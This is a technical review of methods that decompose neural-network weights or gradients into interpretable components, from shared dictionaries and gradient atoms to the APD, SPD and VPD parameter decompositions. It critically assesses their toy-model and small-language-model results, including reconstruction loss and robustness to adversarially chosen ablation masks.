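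$$W_1 = 2A + B, \qquad W_2 = 2A - B .$$

Both dictionaries have two atoms and four coefficients, and every layer computes the same thing with either. But removing $D_1$ leaves the layers with $D_2$ and $3D_2$, while removing $A$ leaves them with $B$ and $-B$. An experimenter who ablated atoms would therefore get different results from the two dictionaries and could draw different conclusions from each.

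The same thing works for any number of atoms. Take any invertible $S \times S$ matrix $R$, mix the atoms with it, and undo the mixing in the coefficients:

$$D'_t = \sum_s R_{ts}D_s, \qquad c'_{l,t} = \sum_s c_{l,s}\,(R^{-1})_{st} .$$

This is the same non-uniqueness that matrix products have, applied to whole layers. In the earlier example of two matrices that share atoms, the factorisation was unique because each atom had to have rank one, and a mixture of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Zhussip and colleagues don't limit the rank of their atoms, so every mixture is allowed.

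The freedom to mix also affects the correlations they report between atoms. In their smallest dictionaries, which have two atoms, the cosine similarity between the atoms is 0.25 for queries, −0.30 for keys, 0.51 for values and 0.47 for outputs. They describe these correlations as low, but two random matrices of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.001. They also report more correlated pairs as the dictionaries grow, which they take as a sign of redundancy.

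The correlation between two atoms can be reduced to zero without changing the network, by subtracting from the second atom its component along the first and adjusting the coefficients to compensate. Perplexity fell from 74.8 with two atoms to 70.7 with eight, so the extra atoms in the larger dictionaries were useful despite their correlations.

Another comparison by Zhussip and colleagues has the same kind of problem as evidence about function. Perplexity was 85.0 when queries, keys and values shared one dictionary of 12 atoms, and 72.8 when each had its own dictionary of four. They conclude that a single dictionary constrains the model too much. But the shared dictionary could contain all three separate ones, with zeros for the coefficients that aren't needed, so it can express everything they can. The difference must therefore come from how well training went.

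### Sparse coefficients

One way to restrict mixing is to require many of the coefficients to be zero, because most mixtures would fill the zeros in. Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2025), in *CoSpaDi*, do this with much smaller atoms, which are vectors rather than matrices. Each number that a weight matrix outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each output has its own read direction. CoSpaDi rebuilds every one of these read directions from a subset of the atoms in a common dictionary. In a truncated SVD, by contrast, all outputs draw on the same few directions. Each CoSpaDi atom is thus the read direction of a rank-one component, and its coefficients form the write direction, which contains many zeros. (SWD makes both factors sparse.)

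A "sparse" output here can still use many atoms. For one matrix in Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 inputs and 12,288 outputs, cutting storage by a fifth leaves room for 3,932 atoms, and each output uses half of them (1,966). That is sparse enough to save space, but nobody could understand an output by reading a list that long.

To fit the dictionary, Makhov and colleagues alternate between choosing coefficients for fixed atoms and improving the atoms for a fixed pattern of zeros. They try to preserve each layer's outputs on a sample of 256 texts rather than the weights. At 20% compression of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, matching the weights alone raised perplexity from 11.6 to about 330,000, while matching the outputs raised it to 64. Small errors in the weights can do great damage if they lie along directions common in the model's activations.

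On LLaMA-3-8B, the same degree of compression reduced average accuracy from 70.4% to 61.8%, while an SVD method that also used sample texts reduced it to 54.1%. At 40% compression, the accuracies were 40.7% and 32.0% respectively. On LLaMA-2-7B at 20% compression, sharing dictionaries between layers raised accuracy to 59.3%, from 57.3% with one dictionary per matrix. The original model's accuracy was 65.1%.

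Sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not guarantee a unique answer. Makhov and colleagues note that different starting points may lead to different solutions, and they used a single random seed in all their experiments. Such variation would be a serious problem for interpretation, though hardly for compression, where any good solution will do. An atom that appears in one run and not in the next is a poor candidate for a part of the original network.

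Both compression papers measure accuracy, perplexity, size and speed, but neither tests what an atom does. Zhussip and colleagues also plot how much each layer uses each atom, but they don't remove an atom to see which behaviour suffers, or look for the inputs on which it matters. The results are evidence that the layers are redundant and that these dictionaries represent them more compactly than some other methods do. They give no evidence about whether the atoms are readable or modular.

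### From weights to gradients

A dictionary can also describe changes to the weights. The gradient of the loss on a document contains one number per weight, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the model's predictions of the document. Documents that require the same computation should have similar gradients, so if a few atoms can rebuild each gradient, the atoms may correspond to separate computations.

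Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tested this idea on the toy model of superposition, whose correct components were known. The model had five features in two dimensions. They learned five directions in weight space that could reconstruct the gradients using only a few directions at a time. Each direction matched the weights that compress and recover one feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference between features. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for that direction's feature, and moving far enough switched that output off.

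*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied a dictionary of gradients to the language model Gemma-3 4B. The model had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small low-rank additions to them. The additions had 2.2 million parameters in 136 matrices, and the training data were 5,000 instructions with responses.

1. Compute the gradient for each document with respect to the 2.2 million parameters.
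2. For each of the 136 matrices, keep only the gradient's components along 50 directions, chosen by an approximation of the loss's curvature called EKFAC. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Divide each number by the square root of the curvature in its direction. Without this step, a few directions in which the loss is very sensitive would dominate the dictionary.
4. Scale every document's gradient to length one, and learn 500 atoms with a penalty on nonzero coefficients.
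5. Reverse the projection to turn an atom back into a change to the 2.2 million parameters.

Rosser set the penalty so that atoms were active on about 100 documents each. With a weaker penalty, a typical atom was active on about 2,500 documents and blended unrelated patterns, while a stronger one made every coefficient zero.

These atoms are directions in which further training would push the parameters. They don't add up to the model's weights, or even to the LoRA additions. If the model already predicted a response with certainty, the gradient would be zero, although the model would still have to compute something to make the prediction. Chrisman and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs on two randomly paired inputs. This gradient doesn't vanish just because the model is right.

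### What the gradient atoms corresponded to

To rank the atoms, Rosser took the 20 documents on which each was most active and averaged the cosine similarity of their original gradients over all pairs:

$$\text{coherence}(j) = \frac{1}{20 \times 19}\sum_{a \neq b}\cos(g_a, g_b) .$$

The score is 1 if all 20 gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because it uses the full gradients, a high score is unlikely to be a by-product of the projection. But the atom is used only to choose the documents, so the score measures how similar their gradients are to one another and does not directly measure the atom's effect.

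Only five of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5. Their documents were short factual questions (0.725), grammar corrections (0.672), yes-or-no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and classification into several categories (0.614). Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser regards most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

The readable atoms grouped documents by the kind of task rather than by topic, so there was an atom for arithmetic but none for history. Three atoms concerned grammar correction and five concerned code. These may reflect real differences, such as between programming languages, or the dictionary may have split one pattern into several atoms. Two atoms that Rosser labels "refusal" were active when the model asked for missing input, so the label does not refer to refusing harmful requests. All these descriptions come from manual inspection of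 the top 20 documents. The most coherent atoms belong to formulaic tasks, whose gradients would be easy to group by other methods too.

### Steering with gradient atoms

Rosser then added five of the atoms to the LoRA parameters, or subtracted them, at five strengths. Each atom had 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and 40 were neutral. A simple pattern-matching program counted how often the behaviour occurred. The table gives the highest and lowest rates over all ten settings.

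| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code block | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted list | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered list | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The clearest success is the bulleted list. At a rate of 94%, bullets also appeared in most answers to the neutral questions, so the atom pushes the model towards bullets whether or not the question calls for them. The increases for missing input and numbered lists are too small to distinguish from chance, since a rate near 50% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. Even the 12-point increase in yes/no answers is weak evidence, because it is the best of ten attempts.

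Suppression worked better, though Rosser's statement that all five behaviours fell to near zero is wrong for code, which never fell below 28%. The yes/no count may also have fallen partly because the model lost coherence at high strengths, and an incoherent answer doesn't begin with "yes" or "no". When Rosser suppressed requests for missing input, the model replied "Okay." to incomplete instructions, and the opposite change made it wordier. This atom may therefore control the length of answers more than whether the model asks for missing input.

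An atom's coherence score did not predict how well it steered. The bulleted-list atom had the largest effect but one of the two lowest scores of the five, while the yes/no atom had the highest score but raised its behaviour by only 12 points. Rosser compared the steered models with the unsteered one, but not with models moved equally far in random directions, and did not score side effects on other tasks. The experiment shows that some of these directions can greatly change a chosen behaviour, but not how selective the changes are.

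## Learning components by testing what can be ablated

Ahmad and colleagues used ablation to choose among singular directions that the SVD had already fixed. Parameter decomposition methods instead use ablation to learn the parts, with the constraint that only a few are used on any given input.

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach with three requirements. The components must add up to the network's weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on each input, and each must be as simple as possible. Dropping any one of these allows a useless decomposition. Components that don't have to add up to the weights could describe a different network with the same outputs. If the number needed on each input didn't matter, each individual weight could be a component, since these are as simple as possible and add up to the full set of weights. If simplicity didn't matter, the whole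 network could be one component, since it would add up to the weights and no input would need more than one.

For example, one component might be the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue. These weights may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but the component is still one long list of numbers, with zeros for all the network's other weights.

### Estimating importance from gradients

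Braun and colleagues' Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) trains a set of components, each as large as the network. A training step works as follows.

1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of its outputs with respect to the weights.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each component matters on each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Keep the components with the highest attributions, at an average of $k$ per input, and add up only those.
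4. Run the network again with this sum as its weights, and penalise any difference from the original output.
5. Penalise the components if they don't add up to the original weights, and penalise the ones in use for having high rank.

In some experiments Braun and colleagues also compared hidden activations between the two runs, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right output by a different computation.

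Attributions avoid the need to test every combination of deletions, of which there are $2^{100}$ for 100 components. But they are linear estimates, which can be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and one component is responsible for a score gap of 10 between them. The favoured token then gets 99.995% of the attention. The softmax is so flat at this point that the gradient predicts a drop of less than 0.05 percentage points if the component is deleted. Actually deleting it closes the gap and cuts the token's share to 50%.

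Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, the correct components are the five columns of the weight matrix. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but their lengths were 0.89 times the true lengths. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 0.94. The researchers suspect that the penalty on rank caused the shrinkage by competing with accurate reconstruction. APD worked on the smaller model only after a special adjustment to the attributions.

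A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, trained to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input. Each function therefore has to use several neurons, and each neuron has to help compute several functions. APD learned a component for every function, and these used largely the same neurons as the original network did. Braun and colleagues then deleted half of the components at random. The error usually stayed low when they kept the components for the active inputs, and rose sharply when they didn't. But some components also computed part of a second function, so deleting a supposedly irrelevant one sometimes caused a large error. This mixing was more common when they split the 50 neurons between two layers.

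This is partly due to the choice of $k$. If $k$ is higher than the number of mechanisms in use, APD has to activate extra components and tends to spread one function over several of them. In a real model, nobody knows the right value in advance. APD also needs a lot of memory. Ten thousand components for a model with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers.

### Decomposing the gradient itself

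Chrisman and colleagues' L3D (Local Loss Landscape Decomposition) learns directions from gradients of the difference between two outputs. It doesn't ablate anything, and its directions don't have to add up to the weights. One learned matrix turns a gradient into a score for each direction. L3D keeps the largest 10% of the scores in a batch, and a second learned matrix rebuilds the gradient from them. Training minimises the size of the reconstruction error relative to that of the gradient.

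Besides the toy model of superposition, Chrisman and colleagues tried it on several other networks.

| Network | Directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten inputs mixed into ten outputs through five hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs, computed by four hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

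In the mixing network, the weights that carry different inputs to the outputs overlap, so the mechanisms are in superposition. L3D still found one direction per input, and the mixing coefficients calculated from these directions matched the true ones with an $r^2$ of 0.92. Another network had 30 inputs that switched on and off in six groups of five. L3D was given eight directions and used six, one for each group.

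The 32% error for the squares is partly an artefact of keeping only 10% of the scores. With five directions, that allows an average of half a direction per input, which is too few whenever an input is active. L3D and APD share this weakness because both require a guess about how many parts are in use. Each direction still corresponded to one square, and moving the weights far along it mostly changed that square's output.

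In TinyStories-8M, one direction mattered most where "you" followed "Thank", and another after "Once upon" in a story. Chrisman and colleagues chose ten clear examples to discuss, but judged most of the full set interpretable too. The image directions seemed harder to interpret, despite the lower reconstruction error. In both cases the evidence is mostly lists of inputs. Gradients only describe small changes to the weights, and Chrisman and colleagues say some mechanisms may respond too irregularly for such a local method to find.

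### Random ablation and causal importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), the successor to APD, replaces the estimates with actual ablations. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. This removes the memory problem, because a full component of a 768-by-3,072 matrix contains about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one subcomponent contains 3,840. SPD also doesn't need APD's penalty on rank, because each subcomponent already has rank one.

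Instead of choosing the top $k$, SPD learns a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. An importance of 1 means that the network needs the whole subcomponent, and 0 means that any amount of it can go. In each training step, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1},$$

so that $m$ always lies between $g$ and 1. If $g=1$, the subcomponent stays as it is. If $g=0.95$, it loses up to 5%, and if $g=0$, it may be fully present, absent or anything in between. The masked network must still give the original output.

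The random draws test many combinations during training and also make it possible to correct mistakes. In APD, a component outside the top $k$ gets no training signal, but an SPD subcomponent with an importance of zero is still partly present in most runs, so it does get one.

SPD minimises the sum of four losses. The first makes the subcomponents sum to the original weights. The second compares the masked model's output with the original model's when every matrix is masked at once, and the third does the same with one matrix masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The fourth penalises high importances. Without it, SPD could set every importance $g$ to 1, ablate nothing and reconstruct the output perfectly.

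A tiny network predicts each subcomponent's importance $g$ from a single number, the amount of the activation that lies along the read direction. The penalty on $g$ also discourages unnecessary splitting. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent into two identical halves, the model needs both, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles. The penalty applies to the importances, not the weights, so it doesn't shrink the subcomponents as APD's rank penalty did.

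### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition shows why this method can find parts that the SVD can't. Its weight matrix has five columns, $w_1$ to $w_5$, but only rank two, so the SVD gives at most two components. If the columns form a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so the SVD doesn't determine which two directions to use.

The five mechanisms are the rank-one matrices $w_ce_c^\top$, where $e_c$ selects only input $c$. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents. Five learned the five columns, and the other 15 fell to almost zero. The cosine similarity with the true columns was 1.000 and the ratio of lengths was 0.993, so SPD avoided APD's shrinkage of the columns. The result held across random seeds.

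They then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix between the model's two layers. Five features pass through it, so one might expect five parts here too, but SPD kept only two. With a regular pentagon of unit vectors, it is easy to see why. The identity does have an exact five-part form,

$$I = \tfrac25\left(w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top + \dots + w_5w_5^\top\right),$$

but when only the first feature is present, the first part supplies just 40% of the output and the other four together supply the rest. This version needs all five parts on every input, whereas two parts always suffice. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model.

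On the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD and APD both divided the matrix leading into the neurons by function, but they gave different results for the matrix leading out. APD divided that matrix into about 100 parts. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. This is plausible, since SPD matched the original network's use of its neurons more closely. But they did not know beforehand which answer was right for the output matrix, so this part of the test could not confirm either method.

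SPD's results also depended on its settings. When the penalty on importance was too weak, several subcomponents responded to the same input. When it was too strong, the output matrix split into about 100 parts, as in APD, and the reconstruction got worse. While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this splitting to an implementation detail that let masks fall slightly below zero. Preventing negative masks largely stopped it. So an apparently meaningful split can come from the training procedure, although here the poor reconstruction was a sign that something was wrong.

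SPD also handled a network that spread 102 functions over three layers, which APD could not. However, its results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

### Can overlapping parts add up to the weights?

Components can add up to the weights even in superposition, where the same weights serve several computations, because each computation can account for a share of the same weight. In the diagonal split of the two-by-two matrix in the first section, both components use all four entries, and the top-left entry of 3 is the sum of 2 and 1.

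The five vectors $w_c$ lie in a plane, so they are linearly dependent, but the five matrices $w_ce_c^\top$ are linearly independent because each has ten entries and fills a different column. Superposition can give a network more features than dimensions, but Braun and colleagues don't expect it to have more mechanisms than weights.

A more serious objection is that SPD tends to return a linear map whole, as it did with the identity and the output matrix, and so reveals little about how the map treats individual features. SPD's developers reply that a purely linear map performs only one operation, however many features pass through it. They expect SPD to split a matrix when a nonlinearity after it makes some of the matrix's effects irrelevant.

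In the second layer of the toy model of superposition, a nonlinearity can make a part safe to delete when its feature is absent. This layer takes the dot product of the hidden activation with each of the same five vectors. When only the first feature is present, the part for the second feature adds $w_2^\top w_1$, about 0.31, to the second output before the ReLU. A negative bias and the ReLU then set that output to zero, so deleting the part changes nothing. Without the ReLU, the 0.31 would reach the output, and deleting the part would change the output even when the second feature was absent.

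This reply explains the toy results, but it doesn't show that SPD can separate mechanisms in the most crowded matrices. In the SPD paper's toy models, a matrix often has more parts than its rank but never more than its larger dimension. The totals for the 67-million-parameter model don't show this either. VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across 24 decomposed matrices with a combined rank of up to 18,432, although single matrices could still have more subcomponents than their rank.

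### From toy models to transformers

In language models, unlike these toy models, the importance of a word can depend on the words around it. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. If SPD processes each word separately, it may have to give a subcomponent the same importance at both occurrences of "bank", even if only one matters for the prediction. They added a small attention step so that the prediction of $g$ can use the rest of the sequence.

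They first tested this on an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. A two-layer transformer was given sequences that contained a special marker twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and had to predict the token after the first marker. The model first has to store, at the answer token's position, the information that the preceding token is a marker. At the final marker, it then has to find that position and copy the token there.

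SPD recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent each for the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. These subcomponents were important almost exclusively at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix had 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needs several because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

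When Bushnaq and colleagues set every mask to exactly $g$, the decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's. But their training loss included this same condition, and they warn that nearly perfect reconstruction is trivial to achieve in that case. The match between the subcomponents and the two steps the task requires is better evidence. The first layer's attention pattern still differed from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, since most tokens' attention in the first layer doesn't affect the answer.

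Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, using two sentences as data, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most subcomponents are unnecessary, and training can fill them with new computations that the original model doesn't perform. To make this harder, they masked only a random selection of layers at a time and kept the original weights in the others.

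Christensen and Smith found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". When they removed the corresponding directions from GPT-2's own weights, the probability of the correct sport fell sharply, with little effect on the other examples they tested. For Bryant, the largest drop required removing both directions. After they removed the "Woods" direction, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

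So the directions have a specific effect on these facts, but two sentences are very little evidence about what the directions represent. A subcomponent that is active for Bryant and not for Woods could encode the sport, the player, or any other difference between the names that helps the model predict the sport. Christensen and Smith also tried the edits on 100 synthetic facts to check that they hadn't merely fitted single examples, but they describe their evaluation as qualitative and task-specific.

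### The five losses of VPD

VPD, the method used for the 67-million-parameter decomposition, keeps SPD's subcomponents and causal importances but changes the tests they must pass. Its loss has five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed outputs under random masks | Stalled early training, and poor results under ordinary ablations |
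| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed outputs under masks chosen to do damage | Parts that seem unnecessary only because random masks rarely expose them |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances | Calling every subcomponent necessary |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Packing unrelated jobs into one subcomponent |
| Remainder penalty | Weights that the subcomponents leave out | Hiding computation outside the subcomponents |

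The remainder is the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. VPD includes it as an extra part, so the parts always sum exactly to the original matrix. It fixes the remainder's causal importance at zero, which means the network must work without it. Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise the remainder's size. Fixing its importance at zero should in principle be enough to keep useful computation out of it, but the reconstruction losses never reach zero in practice, and the remainder can have a higher rank than a subcomponent.

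They use a thought experiment to explain why a decomposition has to survive many different ablations. Each text in the training data gets its own component, which produces the model's output on that text when no other component is present. That component is labelled important on its own text and unimportant on all others, and one more component is added so that they all sum to the model's weights. Deleting every unimportant component then gives a perfect reconstruction, but the components are only a lookup table that could be built without examining the model. If some of the unimportant components are left in place, they interfere and change the output, so testing other combinations shows that the decomposition is false.

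The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second. If including unimportant components doesn't change the model's behaviour, the two sets together should still explain it on both texts. Researchers could then build an account of the whole model from explanations of single texts.

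### Two components that cancel

When two components cancel, removing both is harmless but removing either is not, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important. If component A adds an amount $a$ to an output and component B subtracts the same amount, then with masks $m_A$ and $m_B$ the output changes by

$$a\,(m_A - m_B).$$

Wrongly calling both components unimportant does produce an error under random masks, but the average error is smaller than the worst case. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared error is $a^2/6$. In the worst case, with one mask at 1 and the other at 0, it is $a^2$. Training balances this error against the penalty on importance, so for some values of $a$, training on the average error would call both components unimportant, but training on the worst-case error would not.

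VPD therefore runs a second optimiser that adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible. It can only set each mask between the subcomponent's importance $g$ and 1, so it can't ablate a subcomponent with an importance of 1. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this second optimiser, a search could find masks that did much more damage than random ones.

An opponent with complete freedom would be too strict, though. For example, 100 inactive circuits in superposition might each add noise to an output, with half contributing 0.01 and half contributing -0.01. These contributions sum to zero, and random masks typically change the sum by about 0.03. An opponent that deletes only the negative contributions changes it by 0.5. By that standard, all 100 circuits would count as necessary, although each contributes only noise.

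The solution is to stop the opponent from tailoring its masks to a single text. A real flaw in the decomposition, such as a pair of components that always cancel, causes errors on many texts, whereas random noise changes from one text to the next. During training, the opponent keeps its masks from one batch to the next and improves them in three small steps per batch. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start with new masks and use the same ones for every text in a batch.

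The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people would actually want to make. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology will delete many subcomponents at once, and the model should still behave normally on other subjects. It matters much less if ablating some contrived combination of subcomponents causes a failure on a single text. The decomposition of the language model withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one.

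The test may also be too strict because it can split a single mechanism. A mechanism of rank two needs two subcomponents, and the opponent can delete one while keeping the other. If VPD grouped them into one component during training, the opponent would have to delete or keep them together. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes serious problems.

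### Two jobs in one rank-one matrix

Rank one doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent has only one job. Suppose one circuit reads direction $v_A$ and another reads $v_B$, and both write $u$. Then

$$uv_A^\top + uv_B^\top = u(v_A+v_B)^\top,$$

and the sum is again a rank-one matrix. The same thing happens if two circuits share a read direction. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when the activation pointed along its read direction and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way.

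The penalty on importance does not favour separating such circuits. Suppose that, in a batch of 1,000 tokens, two circuits are each needed on 100 tokens, never the same ones. A merged subcomponent is important 200 times, and two separate ones are important 100 times each, so the total penalty is the same. If the circuits were sometimes needed on the same token, merging them would lower the penalty.

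VPD's frequency penalty breaks the tie by making frequent use slightly more expensive per token. For a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens, it is proportional to

$$n\log_2(1+n).$$

The merged subcomponent costs $200\log_2 201$, about 1,530, while the separate ones together cost $2\times100\log_2 101$, about 1,332. Splitting them saves 13%.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, although they give a theoretical reason for the logarithm. An error in a subcomponent that the network uses often does more damage, so describing that subcomponent accurately enough takes more bits. They are not confident that the formula is the best choice, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

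VPD also needs a much more powerful predictor of causal importance than SPD did. It uses an eight-layer transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 matrices across the whole text, including those for words after the current one. Based on the published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Training ran for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model itself. VPD also keeps some of APD's sensitivity to training settings. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a new model usually requires extensive tuning of the learning rates for the decomposition and the opponent, and of the penalty on importance. If that penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once.

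## How well the components rebuild a small language model

In a toy model, researchers can compare the parts a method finds with the known correct parts. A language model trained on ordinary text has no known correct parts, so the first check is whether the parts found can rebuild the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues, who published their VPD results online in May 2026, tested this on a language model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

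Each layer has six attention heads and an MLP with 3,072 neurons. The training text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. VPD decomposed six matrices per layer: the query, key, value and output matrices in attention, and the two MLP matrices. It did not decompose the embedding matrix, which holds a vector for each of the 50,277 tokens and also serves as the unembedding. That matrix contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights, so the decomposition covers the other 28 million.

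### 205 subcomponents per token

| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Important on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as alive if its average causal importance exceeds one in a million. On an average token, only 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, have an importance above zero. That is eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. Even if all 205 came from the MLP matrices, which are the largest, they would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, or under 3% of the weights in the 24 matrices.

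The number of subcomponents varies a lot between layers. The query matrix of layer 1 has 590,000 weights but only 15 live subcomponents. Layer 3, the last before the unembedding, accounts for nearly half of the subcomponents in use on an average token.

The figure of 205 is for one position in the text. Attention also draws on earlier positions, each with its own important subcomponents, so a single prediction can depend on many more than 205. A low count is easy to achieve if you accept bad predictions, so it means little without a measure of fidelity.

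### A small gap in loss, a large gap in training

Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy with different subcomponents switched on. Every row after the first leaves out the remainder, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't cover. As before, $g$ is a subcomponent's causal importance.

| What is switched on | CE, nats | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
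| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by $g$ | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of the original model's training compute that it took to reach the same loss as the decomposed version. Training took 100,000 equal-sized steps, so a score of 11.8% means that the important subcomponents alone predict text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps.

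The percentages drop so quickly because a model's loss falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The original model reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training and 2.72 after 82.4%, so the last 17.6% lowered the loss by only 0.01 nats. The damage looks milder when measured in probabilities, since an increase of 0.23 nats, from 2.71 to 2.94, means that the model gives the correct next token about 21% less probability, as a geometric mean. If a model mostly learns rare facts and subtle patterns late in training, the sparse version may have lost exactly these, but an average over all tokens can't show whether it has.

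The compute figures are probably a little too high. The learning rate fell over the whole run, and models usually improve as it falls. A model trained in a separate, shorter run, with the learning rate falling fully by the end, would therefore have reached 2.94 with less than 11.8% of the computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure. Replacing a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10%. VPD's range of 8% to 27% for all 24 matrices looks better, but the models are too different for a strong comparison. The same increase in loss gives a lower percentage for a model that has trained further along the flat part of its loss curve.

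The version with only the important subcomponents is the most relevant for interpretation, because these are what a person would study. Removing the others raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they are not truly unnecessary and together reduce the loss by about 0.2 nats. Random masks, which leave a subcomponent of zero importance at half strength on average, give a loss of 2.84. Also removing the subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01, so these contribute almost nothing.

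VPD's training against damaging masks lowered the loss compared with an otherwise identical run without it, especially when the masks removed most of the unimportant subcomponents.

### When an opponent chooses the masks

Masks chosen to do damage change the model's predictions much more than random masks do. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging permitted masks on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

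| Steps of the search | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the masked model gives about 44% as much probability as the original model to the tokens the original predicted, again as a geometric mean. Its generated text still makes some sense. An even guess among all 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence of about 8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than such a guess, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. Yet the search could only weaken parts that VPD had labelled partly or wholly unnecessary.

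One prompt shows why random masks are not a strict enough test. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else deleted, and found six. The probability is 0.895 with only these six, 0.969 with random masks on the rest, and below 0.0005 with damaging masks on the rest. When they required the prediction to withstand damaging masks, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and with these the probability fell only to 0.443. So the six are enough to produce the word, but many others normally affect the prediction, including some that suppress competing predictions. Most research on circuits does not use damaging masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues think their result casts some doubt on the circuits found without them.

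Some robustness is therefore necessary, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider complete robustness too strict a requirement because inactive circuits add noise. They concede that these circuits are slightly involved in the computation, and that an explanation without them is only mostly faithful. But that explanation is far shorter, and it fails only for very particular ablations on very particular texts.

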